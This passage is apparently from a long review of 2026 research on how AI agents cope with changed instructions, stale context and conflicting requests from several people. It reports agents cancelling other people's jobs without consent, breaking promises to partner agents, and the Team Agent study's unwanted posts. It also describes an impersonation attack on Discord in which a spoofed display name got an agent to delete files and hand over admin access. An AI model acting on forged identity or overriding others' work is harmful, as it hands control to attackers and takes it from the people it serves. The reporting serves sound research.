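The researchers also replaced the task with a different one and left everything else unchanged. In one case, a small model correctly restated the new task, to put two cellphones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the old task required. *STALE* (2026) describes a similar failure by an assistant with a long-term memory. The assistant acknowledged that the user's night shifts now left only one free evening a week. But when the user made a request based on the old routine of two meetups with friends, the assistant went along with it. Both models had apparently understood the change, so a clearer message would not have helped.

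In ordinary conversation, models also tend to stick to their earlier answers. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined math and programming problems that models could usually solve when given all the information at once, but got wrong when given it over several messages. Depending on the case, more than 70% to 90% of the errors stemmed from the model's earlier responses. The final answer also resembled the previous one about equally often whether the earlier conversation had been helpful or misleading. The models were small and another model classified the errors, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current agents.

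### What SWE-Shift's controls rule out

If old history and outdated information cause these failures, removing them should help. Huang and colleagues tried this in SWE-Shift, their test in which something changes during programming work. They gave five of their agents three kinds of help, adding one at a time:

1. a notice that something had changed
2. a fresh look at the current state
3. removal of the dialogue from before the change.

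Paired success, which requires an agent to succeed both with and without the change, rose by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points with all three. Removing the dialogue produced the largest gain for four of the five agents. The final scores were still only 10.89% to 17.54%.

The researchers also varied how many tokens an agent could use after the change. The normal limit was one million. Each doubling up to four million added between 0.79 and 2.67 points, but going from four million to 16 million added only 0.19 to 0.28.

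This rules out a shortage of tokens as the main cause. In InterruptBench, too, failing agents often did more work. On the four tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without an added requirement but failed after receiving one, the agent took almost 22 more actions on average.

The controls also show that an agent may still fail when someone tells it about the change, shows it the current state and clears away the old conversation. But this help did more than the low final scores suggest. Paired success can hardly exceed an agent's success rate when nothing changes, and for one of the five agents, Qwen3.8-27B, that rate was only 13.17%. With all three kinds of help, its paired success was at least 10.89%, so it probably kept about four-fifths of its successes or more, compared with 30% without the help. For MiniMax-M2.7, the same calculation gives roughly 60%, up from 28%. These estimates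 assume that the help didn't also raise the agents' success rates when nothing changed, but it may have.

If the estimates are about right, the five agents' remaining failures came largely from tasks they couldn't do anyway. The published ranges are too low to include any of the four strongest agents, such as GPT-6 Astra. A change causes those agents to fail far more tasks that they would otherwise complete, so testing the same help on them would be more informative.

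### A current list and a shorter history

The best-supported remedy is to give the agent a short, current statement of the task and less of the old conversation. In DynaRev, combining the instructions into one request raised the share of requirements met by about seven percentage points. Selecting the relevant history also helped in Switch-SWE.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, compared ways of shortening the history in eight simulated environments. These are the average scores of two small models:

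| What the agent keeps | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 54.4 | 64.6 |
| The latest six rounds | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Up to twelve rounds, then a cut back to the latest one | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| The same cut, with a summary of what came before | 68.8 | 67.5 |

The summary added nothing on average, so Wan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of summarizing to removing old rounds. But the goals in these environments never changed, and early details seldom mattered as much as they would in an office. Priya's agent, for example, still needs the £20 rule on day three. A list of active requirements would let it drop the old conversation without losing the rule. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites related findings that detailed records of past work can make it harder for agents to adapt to a new task, while general procedures carry over more reliably.

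The list should also state what the agent has to undo. In the stock simulation, GPT-5-mini recovered completely from another model's drift when its instructions made clear that the budget included stocks it already held, but it struggled without that detail. So after Omar's change of mind, "Omar travels by train, so cancel the 8:10 flight and correct the itinerary" is a better entry than "Omar travels by train".

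Someone has to keep the list up to date, or it will cause the same problem it was meant to solve. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents whose standing instructions contained an outdated line. In one case, Claude Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs, even though the bug report named the right location. When agents found the right file within their first two tool calls, none went to the old location. An outdated line can also be hard to trace. Agents mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of the 133 runs that followed an outdated instruction.

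A list also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes automatic reminders that Meta has tried. While a coding agent works, a second model reads its recent steps and inserts a correction if the agent has strayed. Among agents that had departed from the user's request, 87.8% recovered in sessions with one correction and 78.5% in sessions with several.

These rates overstate the benefit. A model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, and it counted an agent as recovered if the agent had stopped the fault and was making progress, whether or not it finished the task. Some agents would also have recovered without help. In comparisons with and without the corrections, faults of all kinds fell from 18.6% to 15.1% of checks, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of failed recoveries and found that the agent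 had ignored the correction in 37% of them.

About a quarter of the successful recoveries examined came from reminding the agent of its original task with an updated plan. After a mid-task change, a reminder of the original task could send the agent back to the wrong task, so the second model also needs the current list.

### Rereading, rechecking and checkpoints

Forcing an agent to reread a file helps when its information is outdated. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent reads in a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of at least 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. Asked about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify, because its history still contains the old version of the file. It would have answered correctly if it had opened the file again.

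Of the additions after the notice in SWE-Shift, a fresh look at the current state helped Qwen3.8-27B the most, adding 2.89 points. Timing also matters. In one SWE-Shift case, an agent regained access to the current evidence, edited the code, and never consulted the evidence again. Even after rereading, an agent still has to act on what it finds. In the map example, it would find the old address in the "From" field and still have to change it.

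An agent may also need to correct its own notes. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that tries to overwrite a shared version of the code because its notes still list that version as unprotected after somebody has protected it. Blocking the command prevents the damage, but the agent may try again in a later task because its notes are still wrong. StateWise corrects the note before having the agent plan again.

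Rechecking earlier work takes more judgment, because the agent has to determine what depends on the change. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) proposes listing what a draft answer takes for granted and marking each item as valid, stale or unknown. A further check is to go through the facts that have changed and see whether the draft relies on any of them. In the map example, the agent would start from the changed address and find that both travel times depend on it. However, these dependencies are a model's estimates, and the list of changed facts may be incomplete.

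Agents' own checks have been unreliable. Rebuilding the plan after every report helped only slightly in Async-RBench, and most failed runs in FeatureLoop lacked a proper check. BOBA-Bench's results suggest that reports from outside the agent are more dependable.

Software can do some of the checks itself. *Always-On Agents* cites evidence that agents violate a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when they have recalled it. It describes a proposal to turn each correction into a small rule that the agent must satisfy before it can finish. For the map, the rule would be that the "From" field contains Randyland. This should work well for an address or a spending limit, but a rule for "make the report less formal" would be hard to write.

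Checkpoints, which let an agent return to a saved state or let a person review the work before it continues, have the weakest support. StreamBench found mixed results from returning to an earlier point. It didn't test how often an agent should save its work or stop for a check, so frequent checkpoints are still untested as a way to handle mid-task changes. A checkpoint also preserves any drift that has already happened, and the stock simulation suggests that any model that resumes from it may continue that drift.

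### Training on changed tasks

Ordinary training may be part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues trained seven models to imitate recorded agent work, the models' attention to the task description kept declining. In most settings, the models also became more likely to repeat the old action after the task had changed. A model can predict most recorded actions from the preceding ones, so this training does little to teach it to use the task description.

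Their alternative pairs the same recorded response with the right task and with a similar but different one. It penalizes the model if the difference in how well it predicts the response in the two cases shrinks during training. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. The test tasks didn't change partway through, so the gain doesn't directly measure how well the model handles a change.

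Chen and colleagues came closer by testing their method on math problems in which the user first gives wrong details and then corrects them. They trained on conversations where the model did worse than when it had all the information at once. For each final response, the reward was

*R* = *V* + α*S*

*V* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *S* measures how likely the original model would be to write that response if given the complete, correct problem in one message. The weight α is small enough that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. The table shows accuracy on the corrected problems.

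| Model | Before training | Imitating right answers | Reward for right answers only | Reward *V* + α*S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4% | 80.9% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 51.9% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Training that rewarded correct answers produced most of the gain. The extra term made little difference on corrections but helped more when the user only added information, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.3% to 85.7%. Training models to imitate correct answers made three of the four worse at handling corrections.

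These models are small, and solving a math problem doesn't involve actions, such as bookings, that may have to be undone when the task changes. A natural next step is to train a large agent on long jobs whose goals change partway. Tests like FeatureLoop and SWE-Shift already show how to build such jobs with automatic checks. The training would also have to include messages that the agent should question or ignore, because an agent that learned always to follow the newest message would give up its emissions goal if a pension fund sent it an angry email.

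## Working among several people

In nearly all tests so far, the agent took instructions from one person. An agent in a shared channel also has to fit in with the group's unwritten habits and decide what to do when two colleagues want different things.

### An agent in more than 20 teams

Google tried this with Team Agent, which Qadri and colleagues studied. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it sent over 11,000 responses. The agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to files, code and chats as it would a new colleague. It answered requests, but also filed bugs, scheduled meetings, commented on documents and sent private messages without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026.

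People valued the agent most for background work, such as keeping track of projects and finding information, and one called it a "lifesaver". When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that an employee had posted a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat. The lead approved the document. The agent also encouraged two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread. Another participant credited it with finding a bug by a route that no human would have tried.

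It also caused a lot of extra work. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it confidently cited old notes. It mistook differences between successive versions of a document for errors, and one morning a group of developers arrived to find a pile of comments about them. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When an employee told the team that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished poster.

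The agent had the access it needed for all of this, but it made mistakes about things a colleague would learn by working there, such as which documents people still use and who actually handles bugs.

Some of the harm was harder to see. One participant noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it, so nobody helped. Others moved sensitive conversations to private chats without the agent, so it missed some of the background it needed.

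When one participant told the agent to respond less, it agreed, but she couldn't see what, if anything, had changed in its memory. To protect privacy, the developers had kept private conversations out of the agent's group context, but one participant pointed out that a good program manager uses what people tell her privately without repeating it.

Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. The researchers deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so the mix of praise and complaint is weak evidence about users in general, and they interviewed only people who had used it. They didn't measure whether the teams got more done. Eleven of the participants were software engineers, four had used the agent for only a week, and all worked at a company whose staff like trying new AI. Team Agent was also designed to act often without being asked,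 and an agent that did so less might have avoided many of the failures.

Team Agent's main developers are among the paper's authors. Researchers at the same company who hadn't worked on the agent chose the participants and conducted and analyzed the interviews. The developers saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotes, reviewed the finished paper, and helped with the technical description. The paper is hardly flattering to the product, which suggests the separation worked, but everyone involved works for the company that built it.

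### Writing the rules down

Some unwritten rules are easy to write down once an agent has broken them, and writing them down can help a great deal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic where each caller had their own agent. To fit in an urgent patient before a deadline, an agent had to move another patient's routine appointment and rebook that patient. Agents running Claude Opus 5 managed this in 70.5% of cases. When they failed, they often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving anybody.

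The researchers then gave every agent three rules: never offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day appointment, act on what relatives and other callers say, and book before the call ends. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.

This works when the rule holds in every case, as "Don't tag executives in bugs" does. But whether a poster is ready depends on the person making it. One of Google's participants said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what to share widely and what to keep within the team.

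For such cases, some teams limited what Team Agent could do. One treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend starting every team agent this way and letting it act unprompted only as it proves reliable. That seems sensible, though they didn't compare teams that did this with teams that didn't.

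### Two requests, an hour apart

Suppose Priya writes to the agent at ten o'clock, "Finish the April claims today." An auditor is coming tomorrow morning. At eleven, Omar writes in the same channel, "Do the board papers first." The agent's daily spending limit leaves enough for only one of the jobs. Omar doesn't know about the auditor, and Priya doesn't know that the board won't meet until next week.

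If the agent follows the latest message, it does the board papers, and the auditor finds the claims unfinished. This rule works well when Priya changes her own request, because her newest message usually reflects what she wants now. But Omar's message doesn't show that Priya has stopped wanting the claims. The rule also favors whoever writes most often. If Priya repeats her request at noon, the agent switches back to the claims. In Switch-SWE, agents completed fewer tasks when they had to switch between them.

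Following the most senior person gives the same bad result, since Omar is a director, and now Priya can't reverse it by writing again. This rule is reasonable when the senior person knows what he is overriding. It doesn't help when two directors disagree, and it would let Omar change the £20 rule in passing even if he has nothing to do with expenses.

Letting the task's owner decide would prevent that. Only Priya could change the £20 rule or cancel the April claims, so the agent would know not to drop the claims if a colleague told it to forget about April. But Priya owns the claims, Omar owns the board papers, and they disagree about which comes first. Task ownership can't settle this unless somebody also owns the agent's schedule. It can also leave a task stuck while its owner is on holiday.

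Or the agent could tell both of them about the spending limit and ask. Omar would reply that next week is fine, and the problem would be solved. Asking is the only one of the four rules that reveals the facts about the auditor and the board. But it fails if Omar is on a plane, and in a busy channel the questions would soon annoy people.

A team would probably do best if the owner of a task decides what it requires, one named person decides the order of tasks, and the agent asks when that doesn't settle the matter. While the agent waits for an answer, it can continue with the April claims, because Priya gave a deadline and Omar didn't.

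### How models handle conflicting instructions

Existing tests mostly measure how well models apply the rank rule. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on sets of requests from simulated colleagues of different rank. In one example, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new product and draft an announcement, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The model must list the requests it accepts and carry them out.

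The researchers scored the lists with HiL-Bench's formula for questions, which penalizes both accepting a wrong request and rejecting a right one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9%. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1%, while GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%. Conflicting requests also made the work less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2% accuracy when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

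The best models can evidently follow a chain of command when someone sets it out for them. But in this part of the test, the model receives all the requests together, with each sender's rank attached, and answers once. Priya and Omar write an hour apart, with work in between, and deciding by rank would be wrong in their case. Yang and colleagues warn that they use a fixed hierarchy only for the test and don't recommend it. They would base authority on explicit policies about ownership, delegation and consent.

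Models do much worse with many levels of authority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged instructions with up to 12 priority levels and told the models to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted. A typical programming task had 12 instructions about style, such as how far to indent, and six of them still applied once the conflicts were resolved. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of all tasks. Missing one instruction was enough to fail a task, so the models resolved a much higher share of the individual conflicts correctly.

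Details that shouldn't matter also changed the results. Reversing the numbering so that the higher number took priority lowered the share of programming tasks completed by about 8 percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Shifting the numbers slightly, without changing their order, switched the outcome between success and failure on 8% to 17% of tasks for five of the six models tested. Newer models have since replaced all six.

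The way messages reach a model can determine whose request it follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models with public weights pairs of conflicting instructions, changing the delivery but not the wording. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, when both were in a single message. When the instructions came in separate messages, that range fell to 23% to 63%. A scaffold that merges waiting messages might therefore lead the model to follow Priya's request, while one that delivers them separately might lead it to follow Omar's.

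The replies rarely mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.92% of them. That figure excludes replies that followed neither instruction, some of which may have been questions. The leading commercial models might also do better. But if an agent silently picks one side, telling it to ask about conflicts won't help unless it also learns to notice them.

### Checking who is asking

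The models Yang and colleagues tested have a single "user" role for everyone who writes to them, so the scaffold has to add each sender's name to the text, as OpenClaw does when several people write at once. The name is ordinary text to the model, so the scaffold also has to check that it matches the account that sent the message.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an attacker on the chat service Discord who changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent checked the account's ID and recognized that it wasn't the owner's. But in a new private channel, the agent accepted the name as proof of identity and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and give away administrator access.

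An agent that readily drops its plan when a new message arrives is easier to manage but also easier to hijack. The added sentences that reduced models' self-doubt about mid-task updates could also make a model trust a forged message. If an agent is made to accept changes more readily, it also needs a check on who sent them, preferably in the scaffold, before the model reads the message.

A message from a genuine sender may still be meant for a different task. Omar may write "cancel it" about a lunch booking but post it by mistake in the thread about the April claims, and the agent shouldn't drop the claims because of it. How much the agent should check depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the message only changes the order of two jobs, the agent can say what it is doing and carry on, because someone can easily change the order back. Before it cancels a paid booking or deletes a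 file, it should confirm with the task's owner.

Strict checks can also keep information from people who are entitled to it. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, models had to guard confidential data, such as salaries, from people who claimed false authority or kept pressing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for protecting the data but only 60.4% for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1% and 84.1%. Its protection score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% by the tenth.

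In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) moved such decisions from the model to a scaffold. Before calling the model, the scaffold looks up what each person may see and works out whose instructions take precedence. The model then writes to each person separately, without seeing the others' conversations, and a final check substitutes a refusal for any reply that contains restricted information. On the tests by Yang and colleagues, this protected the data against every type of attack with all four models tried, and raised instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points.

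But a scaffold can enforce only the rules someone has given it. It could stop Omar from reading Priya's private messages, but it couldn't determine that an auditor's visit matters more this week than the board papers.

### Sharing the work itself

People and agents on a team also change each other's files. In early 2025, *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) tested whether agents could recover when their version of the code had fallen behind a colleague's changes, using 300 cases from 21 Python projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of seven models, repaired 28.18% of them on its own.

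The agents could also ask a simulated colleague who knew what had changed. They spent less than 5% of their turns doing so, and the option raised success by at most 5.52 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, found the outdated function in about 35% of cases with this colleague and 9% without, but repaired it in only 8% of cases with the colleague and 4% without. Later models handle such changes better. GPT-6 Astra coped with more than half of a colleague's indirect code changes in SWE-Shift, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

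Earlier tests of agents working with people, such as Collaborative Gym, leave the human to settle disagreements. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents without a human. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

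Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In 42% of the 50 failed runs that the researchers read closely, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Pairs that avoided conflicting edits tended to plan early and name exact files and lines.

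The paper's subtitle says that coding agents cannot be your teammates yet, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence because no people took part in the tasks. Khatua and colleagues argue that working with people takes the same abilities as working with other agents. This is plausible, but a human colleague can notice a misunderstanding and repair it.

Newer models still have trouble when each person on a team has their own agent. Besides the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues simulated researchers sharing a computing budget and programmers trying to get their fixes in before a release. The table compares one agent that serves everybody with separate agents that can message each other. The first two rows give the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible, and the last gives the share of urgent cases in which the patient was booked in time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

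| What people share | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Larger groups did worse with the computing budget, partly because many agents never did anything. In groups of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 82% acted at some point, compared with 25% in groups of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did this.

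In the release queue, the agents mostly failed to put the most valuable fixes first. When told the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5's agents did about as well as a group with an extra agent in charge, which reached 97%. Priya and Omar's agent also needs a person to decide what comes first.

In a fourth simulation, which bears directly on mid-task changes, groups of people ordered food or booked a trip together through their agents, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the request was in its context when it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. When the request was missing from the context, the order usually didn't accommodate it.

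The researchers then reran the failed cases with a block that kept an agent from checking out while it had unread messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. A scaffold could do the same for Priya by checking for new messages just before the agent pays for anything or sends an email.

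Teams of agents sometimes do better than a single agent. In the simulated physical tasks of *MECoBench* (2026), most models benefited from a second agent, especially the weaker ones. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which also uses simulated physical tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 84.8% of the time. The work was harder for larger teams there too, though the strongest models still did fairly well.

An AI manager could in principle decide who does what and in which order. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which AI managers split a goal into tasks, assign them to human and AI workers, and revise the plan when priorities change. Across 20 projects, managers based on GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once. A simulator can't show whether people would accept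 such a manager. Some of Google's participants wanted Team Agent to push back and chase unfinished tasks, while others disliked having an agent tell them what to do.
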